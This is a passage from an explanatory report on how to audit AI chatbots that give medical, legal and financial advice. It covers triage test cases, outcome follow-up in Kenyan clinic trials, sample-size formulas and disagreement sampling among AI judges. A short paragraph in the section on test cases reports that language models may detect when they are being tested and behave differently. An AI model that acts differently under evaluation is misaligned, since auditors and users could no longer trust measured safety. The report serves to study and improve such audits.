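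OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower called the study "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios", according to Healthcare Brew (2026). The company told Medical Economics that the tool is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for giving a verdict on a single message. In the study, the tool had to choose one of four letters and was told not to ask questions.

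Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much this mattered. They ran the original cases through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using either the original wording or a version written as a patient might put it, and asking for either a letter or an ordinary answer. These are the results for the four emergency cases:

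| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Too little urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 17% |
| Original | Ordinary prose | 35% |
| Patient's | Ordinary prose | 50% |
| Patient's | Letter | 21% |

Free-text answers scored worse, the opposite of what OpenAI's objection would suggest. But every supposed failure on cases in the patient's wording was an answer that AI judges had classified as "within 24 to 48 hours". For diabetic ketoacidosis described by symptoms alone, the models typically said to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. The four-letter scale has no option for that advice. A physician who reviewed two of these answers without seeing the judges' verdicts considered them safe and appropriate.

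The same physician disagreed that the asthma patients had to go to the emergency department immediately, although three physicians on the original study had used clinical guidelines to set that answer. Since asthma accounted for most of the original failures, the 52% depends partly on a disputed answer key.

These findings don't show that ChatGPT Health's advice is correct. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the underlying models, not ChatGPT Health. Each format also produced new answers, so they can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. Models made their advice conditional on missing information in 60% of free-text answers, which supports OpenAI's point about follow-up questions. Whether those questions help depends on how users reply, and Bean's participants often left things out even though they could talk for as long as they liked.

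Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend writing the patient's replies in advance, so that the model can ask questions before the auditor scores its advice. This is similar to having an actor play a patient for a doctor, and it avoids relying on a language model to play the patient.

Chatbots failed much less often on psychiatric emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 112 cases, 28 of which were emergencies. The chatbots underestimated the urgency in 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%). Of all the chatbots' wrong answers, 97% were too urgent. The chatbots received instructions defining the four levels of urgency and a message containing every relevant fact, so the test was easier than ordinary use in both respects.

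If the 415 trials had been independent, the 95% interval would run from about 3% to 8%. The researchers report a wider interval, 1.8% to 15.9%, because they accounted for the trials reusing the same few cases and chatbots. An auditor who asks 15 chatbots about the same 28 emergencies gets many answers but learns little about emergencies outside the test set.

The researchers also had 50 clinicians rate the cases. Pairs of clinicians gave the same level 63% of the time (kappa 0.50), and at least three quarters of the raters agreed on only 62 of the 112 cases. For the rest, accepting a range of answers is fairer than insisting on one.

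### Why the score isn't an error rate

A test's error rate depends on how many cases of each type the auditor included. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, models chose the right level of urgency in 89% of cases, but half of the cases were emergencies. A program that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50% despite being useless to the public.

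If a test has a different mix of high-risk and other questions from real use, an auditor can partly correct for this by weighting the results. In the study by Xiao and colleagues, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency for 4 of the 50 high-risk questions (8%) and 3 of the other 100 (3%), or 4.7% overall. If only 1% of real questions were high-risk, the weighted rate would be 0.01 × 8% + 0.99 × 3%, or about 3%. To weight the results properly, the auditor needs to know the real mix, which usually requires the company's logs. The calculation also assumes that the test questions at each level of risk are as hard as the real ones.

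Real users' messages may be harder or easier for a system than test cases. The messages in the psychiatric test had a median length of 564 words and contained all the facts needed for triage, and few people in a crisis would write that. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real users would probably get worse results because they leave things out. Bean's results support this argument, but in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* (2024), symptom checkers, language models and laypeople all did better on cases taken from patients' online posts seeking professional advice than on standard cases written by clinicians. The ranking of the systems also changed. An auditor therefore can't assume that tidy cases always overstate how well a system would do with real users.

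Test cases also become less useful once they are published. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (2022) reused 45 published cases to see whether the apps had improved over five years, which was reasonable for apps built on fixed rules. But a language model trained on web pages may have read both the cases and the answers, so its score may partly reflect memorization. Bean and colleagues wrote new scenarios to avoid this, but those are now public too. Keeping the cases secret delays the problem, though it prevents outsiders from checking the answer key, and every test on a live service still reveals the questions to the company that runs it.

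Systems can get every case in an easy test set right and still make mistakes on other cases, so the set no longer shows which system is better. A chatbot that handles all 28 emergencies in a test correctly could still miss one in ten similar emergencies, because a chatbot with that miss rate would pass all 28 about 5% of the time (0.9^28). Ruling out a miss rate of 1% to the same standard takes about 300 cases without a failure.

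A model may also detect that it is being tested, and earlier work cited by Fraile Navarro and colleagues shows that language models behave differently when they do. Lettered options and a ban on the model asking questions make a test easy to detect. Test questions that look like everyday messages and come from an ordinary account should make detection less likely, but an auditor can't be sure that they prevent it.

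### Where the method is strongest

Test cases work well for comparing products, because evaluators can ask every product the same questions on the same day. They also suit outside auditors, since anyone with an account can run them without access to the company's logs.

Repeating a set of test cases after an update can reveal changes that users would miss, and scoring emergencies separately can reveal changes that overall accuracy hides. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared older and newer versions of four chatbots. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, overall accuracy rose by 25 percentage points, but the share of emergencies recognised fell by 3.6 points. That fall is one case out of 28 and could be chance. The newer version of Claude Sonnet was less accurate overall but recognised two more emergencies.

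Reusing the same cases also makes real changes easier to detect. Suppose a service answers 180 of 200 cases correctly before an update and 172 afterwards. If the two tests used different cases, the difference could easily be due to chance. If they used the same cases, the auditor can count the answers that changed. If nine got worse and one got better, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. The auditor should still ask each question several times, given how often Xiao's chatbots contradicted themselves without any announced update.

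A random sample of real conversations would have to be enormous to include enough cases of a rare danger, but an auditor can write as many as needed. Past failures are a good source of test cases. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* tested a symptom checker on real cases reported to the authorities because the patient had received the wrong level of urgency. The checker was 91% accurate, though a case that once misled a person isn't necessarily hard for a program.

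The auditor can also change one detail at a time to find out what causes a failure. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote a case about a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis-line message in all 16 variations that described only the symptoms. When the researchers added normal laboratory results, which don't make suicidal thoughts any less dangerous, it never showed the message.

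## What does following up outcomes add?

Panel reviews and test cases both depend on experts, who often disagree, as they did over the answer key for ChatGPT Health's asthma cases. Tracking outcomes seems to avoid these disputes. If a chatbot tells someone with chest pain to stay at home and an ambulance collects them that night, it is clear without a panel that something went wrong.

It is harder to tell whether the advice was at fault, because people can do badly after good advice or well after bad advice. Auditors therefore have to compare outcomes across many people. The chatbot company has the conversations, but the records of what happened later are usually held elsewhere, such as by a hospital, tax office or tribunal. Linking the two requires the user's consent and a shared identifier. Auditors must also wait long enough for the consequences to appear, but not so long that other events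 in the person's life obscure them.

A comparison group matters just as much. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, and their well-being had improved more than that of people who hadn't.

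A company with only those figures could have advertised that its advice works. But 59.5% of the control group also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, and they too had improved more than those who hadn't. On average, people who had discussed a problem ended up no better off than people who had discussed hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something both follow advice and feel better. (The researchers blocked replies that an automated check flagged as harmful, so the trial couldn't measure the effects of bad advice.)

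An auditor also needs to know what people did with the advice. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports a field experiment in which randomly chosen business owners in Kenya received an assistant based on GPT-4. The experiment found no clear average effect on revenues and profits. Owners whose businesses had been struggling did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

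The two kinds of owner seem to have asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. Otis, Clarke and colleagues, who ran the experiment, explain in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026) that the struggling owners lacked the judgement to filter out generic or misleading suggestions. An expert panel would probably have rated the advice to both groups about the same and missed the harm, but an auditor couldn't have used the profit figures to identify which answers were wrong.

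### Two studies in Kenya

The best evidence on how expert review compares with outcomes comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for about three years and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the record as the clinician types and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red signal before continuing. Because the tool advises clinicians, a trained person can stop a bad suggestion before it reaches the patient.

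*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits that took place after Penda randomly gave half its clinicians the tool. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. In visits after a one-month settling-in period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%.

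Pairs of physicians who rated the same record agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. This casts doubt on the error rates, but less on the comparison between the two groups, because the same panel judged both by the same uncertain standard.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit, and fewer than four in ten answered. Of those who did, 3.8% of the group with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and helped analyse it.

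The next trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), had better follow-up. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, kept calling every day if they got no answer, and lost touch with only 90.

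The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. This measure still relied partly on expert judgment, because two family physicians read a summary of each reported event, without knowing the patient's group, and decided whether it counted as a failure.

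| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median patient satisfaction | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The family physicians also reviewed the records of 2,000 visits, again without knowing who had used the tool. Clinicians with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. Expert review therefore favoured the tool in both studies, but neither found a clear benefit to patients.

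The raw failure rates of 2.2% and 2.0% are slightly misleading. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer failures to one more. This result was not statistically significant either. The direction probably changed because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the other, while another supplied 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics like the first, the raw rates would make the tool look worse than it was.

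### Why the records improved and the outcomes didn't

One explanation is that many of the prevented errors mattered little. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that much of primary care deals with conditions that pass by themselves. Recommending a needless antibiotic for a cold is an error, but most people who take one will recover as they would have without it.

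An earlier study of the tool, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), fits this explanation. Physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations in which clinicians had asked a previous version for advice, and found harmful recommendations in 115. Clinicians appeared to have adopted 67 of these at least in part, yet follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. This is only partly reassuring, because even if one in 30 such cases harmed the patient, there would be about a 10% chance of finding no harm in any of the 67.

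Alternatively, the tool may prevent harm that is too rare or too slow to appear in a 14-day trial. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose who was seen by Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says that without the alert, the boy would have gone home. He might well have got over his cold within a fortnight, and a trial would have counted the visit as a success.

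Reviewers may reward things that don't help patients. Both panels judged care from the clinicians' own records, and the tool prompted clinicians to write more. By the end of the 2025 study, the median note was 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. The largest improvement, a 32% fall in errors, was in history-taking, where a reviewer can most easily mistake a fuller note for a better examination.

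Some results from the 2026 trial support this suspicion. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear improvement in the particular actions they measured. Among patients with a fever whose records they checked, antibiotics were correctly given or withheld in 42% of cases with the tool and 46% without it. The share of adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure who started treatment was 17% with the tool and 24% without it. These groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit, so the suspicion is unconfirmed.

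Clinicians' reluctance to follow the tool doesn't explain the gap. The panel looked at 1,000 visits with red alerts and found that clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% and ignored it in 23.2%. Ignored advice would weaken the tool's effect on the records as well as on outcomes, because reviewers read the records in their final form.

The trial couldn't separate these explanations, because even a real benefit would have been small. Suppose the reviewers in 2025 were right that the tool prevents 13% of treatment errors, that every treatment failure comes from such an error, and that the errors it prevents are as dangerous as the rest. Failures would then fall by 13%, from 2.0% to about 1.7%. Some patients get worse despite good care, so a fall to 1.8% is more realistic. The tool could do better than this if it mostly catches dangerous errors, as its red alerts are meant to, but Agweyu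 and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, to 1.0%.

### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the trial's power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates in the two groups, and chance assigns each person separately, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

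(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. For a fall in bad outcomes from 2.0% to 1.8%, this gives

7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0177) / 0.002² ≈ 73,000.

| What changes | From | To | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outcomes fall by a tenth | 2.0% | 1.8% | 73,000 |
| Bad outcomes fall by five per 1,000 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 11,000 |
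| Bad outcomes halve | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2,300 |
| Diagnostic errors fall as in the 2025 Penda study | 34.5% | 29.0% | 1,100 |
| Consultation errors fall as in the T-Tech trial | 25.9% | 9.3% | 80 |

The difference between the rates affects the required sample size most because the formula squares it, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Eighty conversations per group can therefore be enough to detect a large improvement in expert-rated errors, while a trial of nearly 10,000 patients can miss a small but worthwhile improvement in outcomes. Five fewer failures per 1,000 patients would be worthwhile for a tool that costs four cents per patient, but the Penda trial had less than half the patients it needed to detect that reliably.

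Randomising by clinician raises the numbers further. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient provides less new information. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of patients per clinician and *ρ* is the correlation between their outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per clinician and a multiplier of 1.5, which implies a correlation of only 0.006. Even so, the 73,000 per group would become about 110,000. In the story about Njeri, which Michigan Public republished from the American radio network NPR, Bilal Mateen, another of the researchers, says that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. That estimate rests on its own assumptions, but the scale is similar.

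A company with a large consumer chatbot could avoid the multiplier by randomly assigning individual users to an old or a new version, and it could enrol 146,000 of them in a day. Learning their medical outcomes would be the hard part. The Penda researchers had to phone every patient at least twice to follow fewer than 10,000 of them.

### Outcomes that nobody records

A large sample doesn't help if mistakes go unrecorded. Suppose 10,000 people file tax returns using a chatbot's advice, and the advice puts a mistake in 1,000 of them. If the tax authority checks one return in 100 at random, it will find about 10 of the mistakes, and anyone who knows the checking rate can multiply by 100 to estimate the total. But tax authorities tend to pick suspicious-looking returns, so they may never find a mistake that makes a return look ordinary.

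The problem is worse when the advice affects who gets checked. Suppose 1,000 users have a dangerous illness. A chatbot sends 800 of them to a hospital, where doctors diagnose them all, and wrongly tells the other 200 to stay at home. Of those 200, 50 get worse and come to the hospital anyway. The rest recover unaided, go to a different hospital or die without anyone connecting the death to the chatbot. Based on the hospital's records, which contain 850 cases, the chatbot correctly referred 94% of ill users, but it actually referred only 80%.

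More hospital records would make the figure more precise, but it would still be wrong. To correct it, the auditor would need to contact a random sample of the people told to stay at home, including those who never sought care. The Penda trial made follow-up calls like this, but to people who had already come to a clinic. People who follow a chatbot's advice instead of visiting a clinic are much harder to find.

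How much outcomes can reveal depends on the subject:

| Advice | Usual delay | A mistake may show when | A mistake may stay hidden when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Hours to days | The patient gets worse and seeks care | The patient recovers anyway |
| Prescriptions | Days to months | A side effect appears or the illness persists | The illness would have passed without medicine |
| Benefit claims | Weeks to months | The office rejects the claim | The person never claims |
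| Tax | Months to years | The authority checks the return | Nobody checks, or the person overpays |
| Litigation | Months to years | A court rejects the case or a deadline passes | The parties settle, or the person drops a good claim |
| Pensions | Decades | The person retires with too little | Markets, pay or new rules obscure the cause |

Triage is the best candidate for following up outcomes, because serious consequences often come quickly and hospitals record them. With benefit claims, a rejection letter usually includes a reason, so an auditor can tell whether the claimant missed a deadline that the chatbot got wrong or earned too much to qualify. But someone the chatbot wrongly told not to claim gets no letter. In every domain, advice that wrongly discourages someone from acting leaves the least evidence, so outcome tracking is weakest on some of the omissions that users are least likely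 to notice.

Unlike triage, pension advice takes so long to show results that the company will have replaced the model many times before the user retires. Researchers therefore simulate the outcome. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* describes work by Taha Choukhmane, who found that following AI advice would bring people closer to the saving and spending patterns that standard economic models recommend. However, the AI gave poor advice on adjusting spending after a change in income, and recommended drawing down too little of people's savings in retirement.

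Stanford's business school describes similar simulations in which many people who followed AI advice retired with more than $1 million. Around 40% of the people who had written the questions had less than $10,000 in savings. But simulated savers follow the advice they are given, and the business owners in Kenya show that a lot can depend on which parts real people choose to follow. The economic model also replaces expert judgment as the standard for good advice. The method is closer to a test case with a known answer than to outcome tracking, and people who reject the model's assumptions will also reject its assessment of the advice.

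### Faster substitutes

When real outcomes take too long, an auditor can look for earlier signs of trouble. Repeat contact is the easiest to measure, since a service can often see it in its own logs, but it can be lower among patients who received worse care. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients whose medicines physicians had rated inappropriate later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of patients who had received only appropriate medicines.

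Korom and colleagues suggest that patients went elsewhere when they felt they hadn't got the medicine they needed, whether or not they needed it. The two groups of patients may also have differed in other ways, because the prescriptions were not assigned at random. Still, a clinic that tried to reduce outside visits could encourage bad prescribing. A drop in such a signal sometimes accompanies better advice, as when transfers to human operators fell along with errors in the T-Tech trial, but a service needs to check whether a drop means better or worse advice before using the signal as a target.

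The judgment of a professional who sees the person later is better evidence than a panel's, because an emergency doctor, for example, has examined the patient and seen test results, while the panel has only the conversation. The specialist who confirmed the boy's heart defect could settle a question that no reviewer could have settled from Njeri's notes. However, the auditor has to guard against hindsight, because advice can be reasonable given the facts available at the time and still turn out wrong. It is best to ask the doctor for the diagnosis, then have someone else judge whether the chatbot should have suspected it from what the user had said.

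What the professional is asked also matters. In the trial in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot interviewed patients and wrote a report for the specialist they were about to see. Specialists rated the coordination of care at 3.69 on average for patients who had used the chatbot alone, compared with 1.73 for those who hadn't used it. Consultations were also 28.7% shorter. Both results matter to a busy hospital, but a confident report with the wrong diagnosis could also shorten a consultation. The trial could have measured an error rate by asking specialists to record their own diagnosis before opening the report.

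Follow-up surveys can reach people who never see a professional, if they reply. The response depends heavily on the effort put into follow-up. In the two Penda studies, about 39% of patients answered the routine calls, while about 99% stayed in the trial. A low response rate is especially harmful if people who regret acting on the advice are less likely to reply, as may also happen with ratings.

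Surveys should ask about events, such as whether the benefits office accepted the claim, instead of whether the advice helped. When Luettgau and colleagues asked whether following the advice had made people feel better, those who had followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. The gap was the same for people who had only talked about hobbies.

Auditors can also start from known harm and check what the tool advised. Penda lets any member of staff report a safety concern, and Korom and colleagues reviewed all 12 reports from the ten weeks of their study. AI Consult had run silently for clinicians without access to it, so the reviewers could see what advice it would have given. In three of the five cases from that group, including the death of a young adult with chest pain, it had raised red alerts that might have prevented the lapse if the clinician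 had seen them. In three of the seven cases from clinicians who had access, the tool had failed to suggest a safer alternative, for instance to a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

Twelve reports can't give an error rate, because they depend on staff noticing a problem and choosing to report it. But each one connects a particular piece of advice, or its absence, to something that happened to a patient. An auditor can turn the unsafe prescription into a test case and search the logs for similar ones, which would be impossible with a treatment failure rate of 2.2% alone.

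## Can disagreement show experts where to look?

If 5% of answers contain an error, an expert reading a random sample has to read about 20 answers to find one. Disagreement sampling is meant to reduce that number by sending experts the answers on which models, classifiers or other reviewers differ.

The auditor starts by collecting several verdicts on every answer. The auditor can have other models answer the user's question, or have the same model answer it several times, and compare the results with the answer the user received. AI judges can each classify the answer as right or wrong. The auditor can also use a classifier built to detect one kind of problem and, if there is one, a clinician's verdict.

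Advice is harder to compare than multiple-choice answers, because two replies can make the same recommendation in different words or with different warnings. The auditor therefore has to reduce each reply to points that can be compared, such as a quoted tax rate or the recommended timing of a doctor's visit. This comparison won't reveal a warning that every model leaves out.

The auditor then scores how much the verdicts differ and sends the most disputed answers to experts. As when human reviewers disagree, the auditor also needs to mix in a random sample of undisputed answers to estimate how many errors all the models missed.

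### Query by committee

The idea comes from machine learning, where experts' labels for training examples are expensive. In *Query by committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed training several models on the same data, then asking for the right answer to the new example they disagreed on most, because the models would learn less from an example on which they all agreed.

Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (1999), in *Committee-Based Sample Selection For Probabilistic Classifiers*, applied this to labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on. They measured disagreement by vote entropy. If *k* committee members vote, and *v* of them choose a particular verdict, the score is

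*D* = −Σ (*v*/*k*) log(*v*/*k*) / log min(*k*, *m*),

where *m* is the number of possible verdicts and the sum runs over those that got at least one vote. If five AI judges mark an answer right or wrong, a 5–0 vote scores 0, a 4–1 vote scores 0.72 and a 3–2 vote scores 0.97.

An auditor needs to estimate how often a model is wrong, whereas Argamon-Engelson and Dagan wanted examples that would improve one. One variant of their method selects examples at random, with more disputed ones more likely to be chosen. This suits an audit because the auditor can later weight each answer according to its chance of selection. However, the original formula never selects unanimous answers, so the auditor would first have to give them some chance of being chosen.

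He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used disagreement among six models from six companies to choose which remarks two education experts would label. The models had followed a written codebook to sort 6,595 remarks by maths tutors into 30 categories, so the study did not test advice. The experts labelled 120 of the disputed remarks and gave their reasons, without seeing the models' labels. Another model then used those reasons to rewrite the codebook.

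On a separate set of 4,032 remarks, the six models' combined accuracy was 53.4% with the original codebook, 64.9% with the rewritten one, and 57.8% with a version the experts had revised by hand over six months. Each expert spent less than three hours labelling the disputed remarks, but they brought six months' experience to the task. The study didn't have experts label 120 random remarks for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from choosing disputed ones.

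In a smaller test on 825 remarks with known labels, accuracy fell as disagreement among three of the models increased. This more directly supports using disagreement to find errors. But agreement did not guarantee accuracy. Even on the ten categories with the least disagreement, the models scored only 0.66 out of 1 with the original codebook.

How experts took part also mattered. When He and colleagues instead asked them to edit a model's proposed revisions to the codebook, accuracy barely changed. This is another reason to have experts judge a disputed answer before they see any model's assessment of it.

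### The audit of Ash

The fullest example from a live service is an audit of Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot. Ash can respond to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in two ways. The chatbot can give the user a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States, and a separate safety classifier reads the user's messages and can display a banner with crisis resources. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) wanted to know how often both failed.

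The researchers drew 10,000 random conversations from September 2025 and had an AI judge read each one four times. The judge flagged 576 for possible risk at least once. The classifier had also flagged 300 of these. Two psychologists read the other 276, on which the judge and the classifier disagreed, and a third psychologist settled any differences between them. They confirmed signs of risk in 45 conversations. Ash had given crisis resources in 42 of those and failed to do so in three.

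All three concerned self-harm rather than suicide. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" as the conversation ended. In another, the user promised to contact someone, but Ash didn't provide a hotline until two conversations later. In the third, Ash calmed a user who wanted to cut themselves but gave no resources, though it had given them a week earlier and gave them again three days later.

The researchers repeated the audit on 10,000 conversations from December. This time they counted a flag only if the judge raised it in at least three of the four readings, because September's rule had produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with.

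| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the AI judge | 576 | 224 |
| Already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

The stricter rule would have caught all three of September's failures. None of them was among the 318 conversations that the judge flagged only once or twice.

Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 3 in 800, or 0.38%, among flagged conversations. But clinicians found no risk in 264 of those 800, so the denominator is too large for judging how the chatbot Ash responds to people at risk. Ash failed in three (3.8%) of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier had missed.

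These figures cover only conversations that the judge flagged. Clinicians also read 600 random conversations from the full 20,000 to look for cases that the judge and the classifier might both have missed, without knowing what either had decided. They found signs of risk in six, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. With no failures in 600, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 0.5% of all conversations.

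That limit is loose because only 1% of the 600 conversations showed any risk. A failure rate of 0.5% would therefore mean failing about half of the people at risk. The judge had also flagged all six cases, but with so few cases, the interval for its sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%.

Clinicians read 344 disputed conversations and found 80 people at risk, or 23%, compared with 1% in the random sample. The random sample contained few cases, but it was the only evidence about conversations that no system had flagged.

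Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, and a fifth had funding from it. The transcripts are private, so outsiders can't check the clinicians' verdicts. The audit also covered only users who had agreed to share their data, and it looked for only one kind of error, so a conversation in which the AI provided the crisis line and then gave poor advice would have passed.

### From disputed answers to an error rate

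Suppose a service gives 100,000 answers, and the models checking them disagree on 10%. Experts read 300 of the disputed answers and find that 90 (30%) are wrong. They also read 300 of the undisputed answers and find that six (2%) are wrong. For simplicity, assume the experts make no mistakes.

The service's error rate is not 30%, because disputed answers are only a tenth of the total. Nor is it 16%, the share of all 600 readings that turned up an error. Each group has to count in proportion to its size:

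0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 2% = 3.0% + 1.8% = 4.8%.

The models agreed on 1,800 of an estimated 4,800 wrong answers, or 37.5%. Experts who read only the disputed answers would miss all of these errors.

The 37.5% is uncertain because it depends on six errors. The 95% interval around 6 in 300 runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%, so the undisputed answers could contain from less than a fifth to more than half of the errors.

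The experts found 96 errors in 600 readings, whereas 600 random answers would have contained about 29. But the estimate of the error rate is only slightly more precise. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays from the truth because of sampling, is

√(0.10² × 0.30 × 0.70 / 300 + 0.90² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 300) = 0.77 percentage points,

compared with 0.87 points for 600 random answers.

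Nearly nine tenths of the remaining uncertainty comes from the undisputed group. Its error rate is low, but it contains 90,000 answers, so a small mistake in estimating that rate has a large effect on the total. An auditor who mainly wants to measure the overall error rate should read more undisputed answers, even though they contain fewer errors.

| How experts spend 600 readings | Errors found | Standard error |
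|---|---|---|
| All at random | 29 | 0.87 points |
| 300 disputed, 300 undisputed | 96 | 0.77 points |
| 160 disputed, 440 undisputed | 57 | 0.70 points |
| All disputed | 180 | No estimate for the service |

The third row gives the most precise estimate possible with these error rates. Its 95% interval still runs from about 3.4% to 6.2%, so disagreement sampling helps only modestly in estimating the error rate. It is much better for finding errors to fix. A company that wants 180 mistakes to learn from should read only disputed answers, as long as it doesn't report the 30% error rate among those answers as its overall error rate.

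### When the models make the same mistake

Companies train models on much of the same text and in similar ways, so different models can give the same wrong answer, which the auditor will then count as undisputed. In the 2026 Which? test described earlier, both Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted outdated capital gains tax rates, so an auditor who used one to check the other would have seen agreement.

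In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Disagreement between models may therefore reveal a smaller share of their errors as models improve.

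Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how much information a panel of AI judges adds. Nine models from seven families decided how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth about

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

independent judges. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2.

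All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. The majority was wrong on about 280 items altogether, so roughly nine in ten of the panel's errors did involve some disagreement. The trouble is that the panel also disagreed on 681 items. An expert who read all of those would have found an error in about 37% of them, compared with 28% of items chosen at random. (Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so real advice might produce fewer disputes.)

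The pattern was similar for legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

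Manrique and colleagues conclude that better models or reliable sources are needed, not consensus. But disagreement sampling can send an answer to an expert when a single model dissents, even if most models are wrong and a vote would fail. There were only five questions that all 15 models got wrong, and some of those were ambiguous or referred to a document the models didn't have. Gemini got 29 questions wrong, including those five, so at least one other model was right on each of the other 24.

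To find those 24 errors, experts would still have had to review all 205 questions on which the models split, two thirds of the total. Gemini was wrong on about 12% of these, hardly more than its 9.5% overall. With 15 checkers of very uneven quality, at least one dissents on most questions. The auditor needs to rank answers by how strongly the better checkers disagree, instead of treating any dissent as a reason for review.

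### Choosing different checkers

One reply to the objection is to use checkers that are less alike. Running the same model several times is probably the weakest choice. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) presented each difficult clinical decision to a range of models ten times. The typical model gave the same decision at least nine times in 82% of cases, and how much its decisions varied on a case was unrelated to whether the case divided physicians. In *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026), a small model answered each of a set of medical exam questions eight times. It gave the same answer every time on 746 questions, and 100 of those answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of its unanimous answers were wrong.

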